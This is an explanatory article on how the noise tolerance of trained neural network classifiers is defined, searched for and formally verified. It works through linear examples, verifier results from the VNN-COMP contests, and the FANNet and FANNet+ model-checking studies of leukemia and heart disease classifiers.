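# Noise tolerance of trained neural networks: how much input perturbation a classifier provably withstands

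## What noise tolerance is and how it can be proved

The noise tolerance of a trained neural network is the largest disturbance of its input that the network withstands without changing a correct answer. The term is mostly used for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the object they show or patients by type of leukemia. Small changes to an input, some of them invisible to a person, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer, and cameras, sensors and laboratory instruments constantly introduce small changes. Establishing noise tolerance takes a proof because it concerns every change up to a certain size, usually infinitely many, and a test can try only some of them.

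A classifier takes an input, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or gene measurements, and passes it through layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies an activation function to the result. Most work on proofs concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained classifier is a function f from lists of numbers to classes.

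Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that proving "this network recognises dogs" is infeasible because it is so hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog. But "small changes to this picture leave the answer the same" is a precise statement about the classifier f, and proving it doesn't require that definition.

### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation, or noise, is a change added to the input. It can be any change up to a stated size, including the most damaging one, and need not be random. That maximum size is the noise bound, written ε, and its meaning depends on how one measures size.

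The usual measure of a perturbation is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.1 lets all pixels change at once, each increasing or decreasing by up to 0.1. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use this norm in *Robustness Margin* because most verification software supports it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. One can also count how many numbers change, or limit each change to a percentage of the number's value.

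In practice, people combine these. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an aerospace industry benchmark that perturbs between 2 and 16 sensor inputs by 5% to 40%. Another benchmark in the same contest, for a large image classifier, perturbs anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

### Robustness, tolerance and robust accuracy

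A classifier f is robust at ε on a correctly classified input x₀ if f(x) = f(x₀) for every x whose distance from x₀ is at most ε. The noise tolerance of x₀ is the largest ε at which f is robust on it. Bosman, Berger and colleagues call this value the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* and list other names for it, including "adversarial radius" and "maximum perturbation bound".

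A network is therefore robust at a fixed ε on a given input if the input's tolerance is above ε, and not robust if it is below. Knowing that the network is robust at 0.05 does not tell us whether the tolerance is 0.051 or 0.5.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly at one chosen ε. Published figures use different denominators, because some researchers leave out the inputs that the network gets wrong even without noise. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and 45 of those 90 robustly, its robust accuracy is 45% when all images are counted and 50% when only the correctly classified ones are.

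The tolerance of a network is the smallest tolerance among the correctly classified inputs examined. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) obtained this figure for a leukemia classifier by lowering the noise bound step by step until a model checker, a program that searches all states of a system, found no misclassification. The definition has to be restricted to examined inputs because some possible inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes. In *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) define tolerance for "an arbitrary input", which, taken literally, would make it zero for practically every classifier. A network's tolerance therefore depends on which inputs are examined, and examining more of them can lower it but not raise it.

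### A linear example

A classifier with two inputs and no hidden layer is simple enough to work out by hand. One such classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and assigns class A when the score is positive. The inputs (3, 2) and (1, 0) both belong to class A. Their scores are 4 and 2, so the classifier gets both right.

Start with absolute noise in ℓ∞. Each number may move by up to ε, and the most damaging choice lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. The first move costs 2ε of the score and the second costs ε, so the worst score is the original score minus 3ε. It reaches zero at ε = 4/3 for (3, 2) and at ε = 2/3 for (1, 0). For any linear score the same reasoning gives

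tolerance in ℓ∞ = |score| ÷ (sum of the absolute weights).

Now let each number move by at most a fraction p of its own value. Then x₁ can fall by p|x₁| and x₂ can rise by p|x₂|, which costs p(2|x₁| + |x₂|) in total. For (3, 2) that is 8p, and 4 − 8p reaches zero at p = 0.5. For (1, 0) it is 2p, and 2 − 2p reaches zero only at p = 1. With the constant term, if there is one, left free of noise, the general formula is

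relative tolerance = |score| ÷ (sum of |weight × input value|).

The calculation for the other two norms differs only in the divisor. Under ℓ2 the divisor is the length of the weight vector, here √5. Under ℓ1 the best attack puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight, so the divisor is 2.

| Measure | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| ℓ2 | 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 | 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 |
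| ℓ1 | 2 | 1 |
| Percentage of each value | 50% | 100% |

The input (3, 2) tolerates twice as much noise as (1, 0) in absolute terms but half as much in relative terms. The ranking reverses because percentage noise cannot change a zero, so an attack on (1, 0) can change only one of the two numbers, while the same percentage changes larger values such as 3 and 2 by more. Both rankings are valid, since the relative measure suits an instrument whose error grows with the reading and the absolute measure suits one with a constant error. Counting changed features works here only with a further limit on the size of each change, because a large enough change to either number flips the answer.

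Over the two inputs in the table, the classifier as a whole has a tolerance of 2/3 in ℓ∞ and 50% in relative noise, with a different input setting the minimum in each case. Its robust accuracy at ε = 1 in ℓ∞ is 50%.

At ε = 4/3 the worst score for (3, 2) is zero. The definition above requires a positive score, so the classifier is robust at every ε below 4/3 but not at 4/3 itself. Kielhöfer and colleagues consider only perturbations strictly smaller than ε, which makes it robust at 4/3 as well. The tolerance is 4/3 under both conventions.

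### Searching for the tolerance

A network with hidden layers has no such formula, so its tolerance is usually found by searching over ε. The search works because a network that is robust at ε on some input is also robust there at every smaller bound. Every perturbation of size at most 0.03 is also of size at most 0.05, so a proof for 0.05 covers it, and a misclassification found within 0.03 rules out robustness at 0.05. The network is therefore robust at every ε below the tolerance and at none above it. This holds for all the measures above, because each bound means "up to ε". It would fail for a test that adds noise of exactly one size, since a classifier may be wrong at 10% and right at 20%.

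Because the answer switches from yes to no only once, one can halve the search interval at each step. Bosman and colleagues credit this observation to a 2019 paper by Vincent Tjeng and colleagues. Halving finds a tolerance among the whole percentages from 0 to 100 in at most seven checks, while lowering the bound one step at a time can take a hundred.

Each check ends in a yes or a no, and the two require different kinds of evidence. A "no" requires only one perturbation that changes the network's answer, called a counterexample. Random tests sometimes find one, but attacks work better. An attack is a program that searches for a counterexample, typically by following the slope of the network's scores. A counterexample of size 0.3 proves that the tolerance is at most 0.3. A better attack may find a smaller counterexample and so lower this upper bound.

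An attack that finds nothing proves nothing, as Naseer, Hasan and Shafique stress. The linear example shows how easily this misleads. At ε = 1.5 the classifier is not robust on (3, 2), since the worst perturbation brings the score to −0.5. But the perturbations that cause an error fill only one small corner of the square of allowed ones, 1/144 of its area. Somebody who draws a hundred perturbations evenly from that square has about an even chance of seeing no error at all. (How likely random noise is to cause a failure is a fair question in its own right, with its own methods.)

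Proving that a classifier tolerates noise of size ε on a given input requires an argument that covers every perturbation within ε. A proof at ε = 0.02 shows that the tolerance is at least 0.02, and 0.02 is then called a certified radius of that input. If an attack succeeds at 0.03, the tolerance lies between 0.02 and 0.03. The gap can come from a weak attack or a weak proof method, and we cannot tell which from the two numbers alone. For the same reason, if one network has a larger certified radius than another, the difference may be due more to the proof method than to the networks.

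### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a noise bound and tries to determine whether the network is robust to noise within that bound around the input. It ends with one of three verdicts: the property holds, the property fails, or no answer, which includes running out of time or memory. The contest's file format encodes the conditions for a counterexample, so the labels can seem reversed. SAT ("satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists and the network is not robust, while UNSAT means that none exists and the network is robust.

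A sound verifier never certifies an input on which the network is not robust. A complete one always reaches a verdict if it has enough time. A verifier can have either property without the other. Kaulen and colleagues include PyRAT, which its developers describe as both correct and complete for ReLU networks, and SobolBox, which samples the input region and may answer UNSAT with what its developer calls high confidence but no soundness. An UNSAT from SobolBox is therefore a test result and gives no lower bound on a tolerance, however good the sampling.

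A sound verifier can be incomplete because fast methods work with estimates. Bollig gives a network with three hidden ReLUs whose output is the larger of its two inputs:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose the input is (1.5, 1.5), the noise bound is 0.5 in ℓ∞, and the class stays the same as long as the output stays below 2.5. Both inputs then range from 1 to 2, so the output, which is the larger of the two, never exceeds 2 and the network is robust. A quick method that bounds each ReLU separately places the first term between 0 and 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third at 0, which gives an upper bound of 3 on the output. Since 3 is above 2.5, the method cannot certify robustness, and since it has no counterexample either, it returns "unknown".

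Splitting the first ReLU into its two cases proves that the expression is at most 2. If x₁ is at least x₂, the expression equals x₁; otherwise it equals x₂, and both x₁ and x₂ are at most 2. The other two ReLUs don't need splitting because x₂ is positive throughout the input range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools still use this method on a much larger scale, computing bounds on graphics processors and splitting cases where the bounds are too loose.

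A verification tool can have bugs even if its method is sound. In the main track of the 2026 contest, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked its counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one such answer. Agate, which its author describes as an early implementation, gave 955. These counts probably miss some errors, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, and a false "robust" is discovered only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

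Proofs usually treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the running program rounds at every step. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. The 2026 rules require the perturbed input to lie exactly within the bound. If the network's output misses the condition for an error by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Rounding matters for a tolerance only very close to the threshold, so the last digits of a reported value are not very reliable.

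### Why exact proofs are expensive

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every case.

The difficulty comes from the case splitting. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether that combination contains a counterexample. So a claimed solution is easy to check, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied, prototypes for a system that warns aircraft of collisions, have 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

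That alone would not show that every method must be slow, since some method might avoid the enumeration. A stronger argument shows that ReLU networks can express 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. 3-SAT asks whether a group of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a, or not b, or c". Edoardo Manino translated this problem into ReLU networks in a contest benchmark. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause can become a single ReLU. For the example clause, ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. Two more ReLUs per variable detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1, so that these can be excluded. The network then has an input that meets the output condition exactly when the formula has a solution. The allowed inputs form a cube, which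 is the set of all ℓ∞ perturbations of size at most 1/2 around the point whose coordinates are all 1/2. A verifier that answered every such question quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Verification is computationally hard even for small networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves it for networks with one input and one output.

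Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The complementary question, whether every perturbation leaves the answer unchanged, is coNP-complete; *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for several forms of robustness. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no comparably short evidence is known for robustness in general. When a verifier reports "UNSAT", meaning that no counterexample exists, the user mostly has to trust the program. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of having verifiers produce proofs that others can check.

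NP-completeness describes the worst case, and actual networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their method could ignore many of the ReLUs, and they proved several properties of the aircraft networks despite the 10⁹⁰ combinations. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of more than a few million neurons are still difficult to verify in practice.

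Verifiers can still run out of time on networks well below that size. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks on six image classifiers with α,β-CROWN, at up to 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them ended without an answer. The share of unanswered checks was highest for a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a noise bound of two brightness steps out of 255. The verifier certified 60.28% of the test images and timed out on 14.33%, so the network's robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. For a narrower network on the same task, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. Because the second range lies inside the first, the checks don't show which network is more robust.

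## A leukemia classifier checked by lowering the noise step by step

The leukemia classifier in *FANNet* is far smaller than those image classifiers. Naseer and colleagues lowered the noise step by step, and their search ended at ±11% of each input value. They posted the study in December 2019 and presented it at the Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference in 2020.

### The data and the network

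The dataset, which Golub and colleagues published in 1999, holds 72 samples from leukemia patients, with 7,129 genetic measurements for each. The task is to tell acute lymphoblastic leukemia from acute myeloid leukemia. Training used 38 of the samples, and the other 34 served as the test set.

Naseer and colleagues chose only five of the 7,129 genes as inputs, using a method called minimum redundancy and maximum relevance. This method selects genes that differ between the two classes without duplicating one another's information. Having so few inputs also makes the later search possible. If each of 7,129 inputs could take just three noise values (−1%, 0 and +1%), the number of combinations would have more than 3,400 digits.

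The network has one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs and two outputs, one score for each type of leukemia. It was trained for 80 passes through the training data, with smaller weight updates in the second half, according to Naseer's doctoral thesis, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks* (2024), which gives a fuller account of the method. The trained network correctly classified all 38 training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

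The study lists six input nodes for these five genes without explaining the sixth, which is most likely a constant. Programmers often supply each neuron's constant term through an extra input that always equals 1, whose weights then act as the constants. The published algorithm fits this reading because it takes two tables of weights and no separate constants. The parameter count in the 2023 follow-up by Naseer and colleagues also fits. It is 141, which equals 6 × 20 weights into the hidden layer plus 21 into a single output unit. Two output units would bring the total to 162, so the count works only if one unit separates the two classes. A constant has no measurement noise, so only the five gene inputs would be noisy.

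### How model checking works

Model checking is a method for proving that a system, such as a piece of software or a circuit, never does something it shouldn't. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and a set of transitions, the steps that can lead from one state to another. A simple lift might have three states: standing with the door open, standing with the door closed, and moving with the door closed. Transitions run both ways between the first two states and between the last two.

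The engineers then write the property they want in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. "G p" means p holds in every state, "F p" means p holds now or at some later point, and "X p" means p holds in the next state. The obvious property for the lift is G(not both moving and open). The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition and looks for a state that breaks the property. If a wiring fault allows the lift to start with its door open, the checker returns the path to that state as a counterexample. If the checker explores every reachable state without finding a violation, it has proved the property.

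Many systems can run forever, so checkers often follow paths only up to a fixed length and can miss errors that occur later. This limit does not matter for a classifier of this type, which receives an input, computes once and gives an answer. Naseer points out that paths of two states, the start and the answer, cover everything such a network can do. The "temporal" part of the method therefore matters very little here, because the model has a huge number of possible paths but each is only one step long.

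A noise vector lists one noise value for each input. The model has a starting state plus one state for every pairing of a noise vector with a class. Naseer illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and two classes. Each input receives noise of either 0 or 1, so there are four noise vectors and 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 states. The network's weights determine which class follows each vector. Hidden neurons don't appear as states because a single transition contains the whole calculation from input to answer.

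### Lowering the bound

Naseer and colleagues first translated the network's weights and activation functions into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. They ran the translated model on the test samples without noise and compared its outputs with the correct labels. This check can catch errors in copying the weights, which would distort every later result. It also identifies the two samples that the network misclassifies even without noise, which therefore have no noise tolerance to measure.

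Next they chose a large range of whole percentages. Within a range of −40 to +40, for example, nuXmv may give the first gene a noise of −37%, the second +4%, and so on. The choice is nondeterministic, which means the checker has to account for every value the noise could take, whereas a random test checks only the noise vectors it draws. The pseudocode in the thesis writes this choice as "rand", which, taken literally, would describe a random test that yields no proof. But Naseer also writes that the noise was lowered until nuXmv could verify the absence of any counterexample, which requires a nondeterministic choice.

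The model adds noise to the raw gene measurement, then normalizes the result by subtracting the gene's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Because of this order, the same percentage of noise shifts a high reading more than a low one. If a gene has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 200, noise of 11% moves a reading of 800 by 88, or 0.44 after normalization, but moves a reading of 200 by only 22, or 0.11. Verification studies more often add noise of the same absolute size to every normalized input. Naseer considers that unrealistic because real disturbances affect the measurement before any processing.

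The property for nuXmv is G X(output = correct label). The X skips the starting state, which has no output yet. When some noise vector breaks the property, nuXmv returns that vector. Naseer and colleagues also wanted to collect errors to study the classes and genes involved, so they rewrote the property to exclude that vector and ran the checker again to get a different one. To find the tolerance, they reduced the noise range and repeated the search until no counterexample remained for any of the correctly classified samples.

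The linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ illustrates the procedure. For the input (3, 2), a search might start at ±60%. Lowering x₁ to 1.2 and raising x₂ to 3.2 gives a score of −0.8, so the search has to try a lower bound. At ±50% the worst score is zero, which still isn't positive. At ±49% it is 0.08, and all 99² = 9,801 pairs of whole percentages leave the classification unchanged. The search therefore stops at 49%, just under the true tolerance of 50%.

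Lowering the noise step by step takes more checks than halving the interval, but it needs only one successful check per sample. This can save work because a successful check has to rule out every noise vector, while a failed one can end at the first counterexample. An upward search from 1% would need eleven successful checks for a sample with a tolerance of 11%. The advantage disappears for samples that withstand the starting range, because their first check has to rule out every noise vector in the largest search space.

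### The result

Naseer and colleagues give the network's noise tolerance as ±11%, because no noise within that range changed its answer on any of the 32 test samples it classified correctly. The network's robust accuracy at that bound is 32 out of 34, the same as its accuracy without noise.

The ±11% figure describes the most fragile of the 32 samples. Naseer reports that a few samples close to the boundary between the classes were highly susceptible to noise, while others kept their classification even with 50% noise, so tolerance varies more than fourfold between patients. Naseer mentions the 50% only once, without saying how many samples reached it, and the results for individual samples in the 2023 follow-up stop at 40%. The ±11% is better supported, because the follow-up found the same value with a much faster version of the method.

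A new patient could well have a lower tolerance than any of these. If the 32 samples were drawn at random from all the patients whom the network classifies correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9% of such patients have a tolerance below the lowest in the sample. (If the share were 9%, a random group of 32 would include none of them only about one time in twenty.) A larger test set would tighten this bound.

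### How the search space grows

With noise from −11% to +11% in whole-percent steps, each gene has 23 possible noise values, so five genes give 23⁵ = 6,436,343 noise vectors for each patient. In general, a bound of ±k% gives (2k + 1)⁵ vectors, and with two classes the model has 2(2k + 1)⁵ + 1 states.

| Noise bound | Noise vectors per patient | States in the model |
|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 243 | 487 |
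| ±5% | 161,051 | 322,103 |
| ±11% | 6,436,343 | 12,872,687 |
| ±20% | 115,856,201 | 231,712,403 |
| ±40% | 3,486,784,401 | 6,973,568,803 |

The number of transitions grows even faster, roughly with the square of the number of states. Naseer counts a transition from every state to every state except the starting one, which gives about 170 trillion at ±11% noise. A sixth noisy gene would multiply the number of vectors by 23, to 148 million. This growth, known as state-space explosion, limits the original method to small networks with few inputs.

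Finer steps also require more computation. In steps of a tenth of a percent, each gene has 221 possible values at ±11%, giving about 527 billion vectors, some 82,000 times as many as with whole percentages.

On a finite grid, exhaustive testing proves as much as model checking. If a program runs the network on all 6,436,343 vectors for a patient and finds no error, the network is robust on that grid for that patient. Testing all 32 patients takes about 206 million runs of a network with fewer than 200 weights, which an efficient program can finish within minutes on a desktop computer.

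Naseer compared nuXmv with an exhaustive test in MATLAB, at bounds of up to ±7%. nuXmv took much longer, but its time and memory grew more slowly as the bound increased. Naseer extrapolates from this one small network that nuXmv's strengths would show more clearly on larger ones. Part of the difference in memory arises because the MATLAB test builds a table of all noise vectors before the first run. A test that generates the vectors one at a time needs hardly any memory at any bound.

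### Noise between the whole percentages

Naseer and colleagues state the ±11% noise tolerance under the assumption that noise comes in whole percentages. Real measurement errors can be fractional. For example, a gene reading can be off by 3.4%, a value the search did not test.

For a linear classifier the omission makes no difference. Its worst perturbation always pushes every input to the end of its range, and at a bound of 11% the ends are −11% and +11%, which the grid includes. A network with hidden ReLUs can have its worst point anywhere in the range. Consider a classifier with one input x and the score

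0.25 − ReLU(x − 100) + 2·ReLU(x − 100.5) − ReLU(x − 101),

which assigns class A when the score is positive. At x = 100 the score is 0.25. It falls to −0.25 at 100.5, is back at 0.25 at 101 and stays there. Every whole-percentage change to an input of 100 leaves the score at 0.25, so a grid search would find no error even at ±100%. But noise of 0.3% changes the answer, and the true tolerance is 0.25%.

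The search doesn't rule out such a narrow spike in the leukemia network, although nothing suggests there is one, and a network with 20 hidden neurons and wide gaps between its classes may well have none. Ruling it out would take an additional argument. Every real-valued noise vector within ±11% lies within half a percentage point, in each gene, of a vector on the grid. If, at every grid point, the correct class leads by more than the scores can change over that half point, the proof also covers all the values in between.

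A counterexample found at a whole percentage still counts when the noise can take any real value. In the follow-up by Naseer and colleagues, three of the 32 samples fail at 20% noise, so the network's tolerance for real-valued noise is at most 20%. The original result of 11% suggests that the search lowered the noise one percentage point at a time. If so, it found a counterexample at 12%, and the upper limit is 12%. The study therefore gives a reliable upper limit on the tolerance for real-valued noise, but not the proven lower limit needed to guarantee a laboratory instrument's performance.

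A verifier that treats noise as continuous could supply it. Case splitting over the 20 hidden ReLUs produces at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 linear problems, fewer than the 6,436,343 points of the grid, although each problem takes more work than a single run of the network. Many of the problems would be ruled out immediately, because some of the ReLUs can't switch within ±11% of a given sample.

### How new the search for a tolerance was

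In *FANNet*, Naseer and colleagues write that earlier verification work seldom tried to determine the noise tolerance itself. They cite Huang and colleagues (2017), who analyse a network layer by layer, and Narodytska and colleagues (2018), who verify networks with binary weights. The remark is a fair description of the many studies that check robustness only at one fixed bound. But some researchers, including Tjeng and colleagues, had already used solvers to compute the distance from an input to its nearest misclassification. *FANNet* cites the 2019 paper by Tjeng and colleagues elsewhere.

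Getting from one question to the other also takes only repeated checks at different bounds, and *FANNet* does no more than that. It has a stronger claim to novelty in its use of model checking, which, to the best of the authors' knowledge, nobody had applied to a neural network before.

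## Two medical classifiers compared: leukemia and heart disease

FANNet gives every combination of noise values its own states, which limits it to very small networks. In 2023 Naseer and colleagues published a successor, FANNet+, that needs only a few states, whatever the noise bound. They used it to repeat the leukemia result and to measure a second classifier, which predicts heart disease. The leukemia classifier tolerates 11% noise and the heart disease classifier less than 1%.

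### Carrying the noise as a symbol

FANNet builds the noise bound into its model, so n noise vectors and C classes give 1 + nC states. FANNet+ instead adds the noise to the input as a symbol, like x in algebra, without listing the values it can take. The states then differ only in the network's answer, so C classes need 1 + C states, a start and one per class, with C(C + 1) transitions. For the leukemia classifier at ±11% noise, the model shrinks from 12,872,687 states to 3, and from about 170 trillion transitions to 6.

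The noise bound moves into the property, which is now

G Φ₁ ∨ F ¬Φ₂.

Here Φ₁ stands for "the answer is correct", Φ₂ for "the noise is within the bound", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The property therefore holds if the answer is always correct or if the noise exceeds the bound at some point. If noise of 30% changes a patient's diagnosis, this doesn't violate the property at a bound of ±11%, because the noise exceeds the bound. Only a wrong answer with noise within the bound violates it, and that is a counterexample in the usual sense. Lowering the bound now requires changing only a number in the property, not the model.

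The small model depends on merging all states that share the same answer. Naseer and colleagues conjecture that one can merge two states when the same basic facts hold in both. This is true for their model, because nothing happens after the network answers, but not for systems in general. A lift, for example, may stand still with its door closed in two different states, only one of which leads to a fault. In Naseer's model, one can even merge all the wrong classes into a single state, so a classifier with ten classes also needs only three states.

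The checker must still rule out every noise vector within the bound, and the longer property is harder to check. But a solver can exclude large groups of vectors at once by reasoning about the formula. Naseer describes FANNet+ as based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for deciding whether a formula that combines logic and arithmetic has a solution. Reluplex is also an SMT solver. Once the noise is a symbol, a model checker solves almost the same problem as other verifiers, which is to determine whether some perturbation within the bound changes the classification.

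The 11% result remains unproven for fractional noise, because Naseer's thesis, which appeared after FANNet+, still restricts noise to whole percentages. In principle the symbol can stand for any real number, and a proof would then also cover noise between whole percentages.

### Faster checks and larger networks

Naseer and colleagues timed both versions on the heart disease classifier, with noise on four of its inputs.

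| Noise bound | Noise vectors per patient | States in FANNet | Average time, FANNet | Average time, FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 81 | 163 | 7 minutes | 3 to 4 seconds |
| ±2% | 625 | 1,251 | 3.8 hours | 3 to 4 seconds |
| ±10% | 194,481 | 388,963 | 24 hours | 15 seconds |

FANNet+ uses three states throughout. The averages cover only inputs on which the network is robust, so each check had to rule out every noise vector. At ±10% noise, FANNet+ is nearly 6,000 times as fast as FANNet. The largest speed-up that Naseer and colleagues report is a factor of 8,000, which is consistent with the leukemia classifier's drop from about 2.4 hours to less than a second.

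Exhaustive testing would still be faster than either version here, since running the heart disease classifier on all 194,481 noise vectors for a patient takes about a second. The symbolic method should compare better when the noise steps are finer or more inputs are noisy.

Naseer and colleagues also write that FANNet+ handles networks with about 80 times more parameters. The larger networks are the 45 aircraft collision networks, which have 13,305 parameters each, or 94 times the leukemia classifier's 141. The factor would be 82 for a version of the classifier with two output units, which has 162 parameters. FANNet+ checked the aircraft networks for four safety properties, each covering a large region of possible flight situations rather than the surroundings of one input. It did not measure these networks' noise tolerance.

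For such large regions, the property can become too big for the model checker, even with symbols. Naseer and colleagues therefore kept some inputs as symbols and fixed the others at random values. This search can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. With a limit of two hours per network, it found violations of one property in 34 of the 45 networks, and for another property it ran out of time on all 45. The largest network whose tolerance FANNet+ has measured is the heart disease classifier, which has 622 parameters, 4.4 times as many as the leukemia classifier.

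In one case FANNet+ reported a violation of a property that both Reluplex and Marabou, a later verifier, had found to hold. Naseer and colleagues confirmed the counterexample with Marabou's own software. However, the counterexample's second input is 3, and the extended version of their paper defines the property only for values of that input from −0.06 to 0.06. The counterexample would fit if they printed the value in degrees, since 3° is about 0.05 radians. Otherwise it lies outside the region that the property covers.

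### Failures at each noise bound

The heart disease dataset comes from a public repository and describes each patient by 13 attributes. The classifier has three hidden layers and predicts whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. It was 90% accurate on the 261 training patients and 86% accurate on the 42 test patients (36 correct). Naseer and colleagues added noise only to the four continuous attributes, because noise is much less likely to affect the discrete ones.

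| | Leukemia | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 141 | 622 |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 3 |
| Correct without noise | 32 of 34 | 36 of 42 |
| Inputs that receive noise | 5 of 5 | 4 of 13 |
| Noise tolerance | 11% | below 1% |

"Below 1%" means at least one of the 36 patients fails at ±1%. The search tested only whole percentages, so the tolerance could be 0.9% or 0.01%.

Naseer and colleagues also list the result for every patient at four noise bounds per dataset. All 272 checks ended in a proof or a counterexample. The counterexample totals follow.

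| Leukemia: noise bound | Patients that fail (of 32) | Heart disease: noise bound | Patients that fail (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±11% | 0 | ±2% | 5 |
| ±20% | 3 | ±5% | 8 |
| ±30% | 5 | ±8% | 10 |
| ±40% | 8 | ±10% | 13 |

A few fragile patients determine the tolerance of each network. In the heart disease data, 23 of the 36 patients keep their classification at ±10%, so most of them come close to the leukemia classifier's 11% or exceed it. Five patients fail at ±2%, and without those five the network's tolerance would be at least 2%. The leukemia figure is just as sensitive to individual patients. Three of them fail at ±20%, and without those three the tolerance would be at least 20% instead of 11%. (Other ways of summarising the patients' tolerances depend less on the worst cases.)

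The two classifiers were not checked at any of the same noise bounds, but a smaller share of patients fails with the leukemia classifier at every bound from 2% to 40%. From 2% to 11%, no leukemia patients fail, while at least five heart disease patients do. Above 11%, the 13 heart disease patients who fail at ±10% must still fail, because a larger bound includes all the noise a smaller one allows. Those 13 are 36% of the heart disease patients, whereas at most 25% of the leukemia patients fail at any bound up to ±40%.

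The two classifiers differ in their data, number of layers and training as well as in size, so this comparison does not show that larger networks tolerate less noise. The leukemia task may also be easier. Its five genes are the best of 7,129 at telling the two classes apart, so the gaps between the classes are likely to be wide. The heart disease classifier makes more mistakes even without noise, which suggests that its classes overlap and that more patients lie near the boundary.

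### Problems with percentage noise

Naseer prefers percentages because inputs have very different scales. If every input is scaled from 0 to 1, noise of 0.01 might correspond to 100 units of one measurement and 1 unit of another, and the larger change may be unrealistic.

The measured tolerance depends heavily on whether the noise is relative or absolute. Naseer also tested a leukemia classifier, with the same accuracy and the same 11% tolerance to relative noise, against absolute noise on the scaled inputs. Its tolerance was below 0.01, the smallest step in that test. Both figures can be right because absolute noise of 0.01 is larger than 11% relative noise for any reading below about 9% of the gene's range. For example, if a gene's readings range from 0 to 10,000 and one patient has a reading of 500, noise of 11% changes the reading by 55, whereas noise of 0.01 on the scaled input changes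 it by 100.

Measuring noise as a percentage of each reading can also mislead, because it leaves zeros unchanged and hardly changes readings near zero. The input (1, 0) in the linear example had the same problem. The classifier can thus appear very tolerant for a patient with several zeros in the record only because the noise never changes those values.

A percentage tolerance also depends on where the unit has its zero. If a classifier reports a fever from 38 °C upwards, an error of one degree changes its answer for a patient at 37 °C. That error is 2.7% of the temperature in Celsius but only 0.32% in kelvin, where the same temperature is 310.15. Changing from grams to kilograms would not affect the percentage, because both units start from the same zero.

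When noise is measured as a percentage of each reading, comparisons between datasets depend on how far typical values lie from zero relative to their spread. If one measurement ranges from 90 to 110 across patients and another from 10 to 190, noise of 10% moves a reading of 100 by 10 in both cases. That is half the range of the first measurement but less than 6% of the range of the second. A classifier that relies on measurements of the first kind will seem less tolerant in percentage terms, even if it separates its classes equally well.

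The classifiers also differ in how many inputs receive noise, with all five genes perturbed for leukemia but only four of the 13 attributes for heart disease. Adding noise to the other nine attributes would allow more perturbations, so the heart disease classifier's tolerance could only fall or stay the same. The difference therefore can't explain why that classifier does worse, but some of the 23 patients whose classification withstands ±10% noise might not withstand it on all 13 attributes.

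How much noise each classifier must tolerate in use depends on the errors of the instruments that supply its inputs. A tolerance of 11% is ample if gene readings are accurate to within 2%, but too small if they can be off by 20%.

### Class bias

The counterexamples also show which class the network wrongly chose. Naseer and colleagues collected as many as they could in five minutes per search. They call a network biased towards a class if noise rarely changes the answer for inputs of that class but often does for inputs of another. A network can have this bias even if it classifies every input correctly without noise, because inputs of one class may lie closer to the decision boundary.

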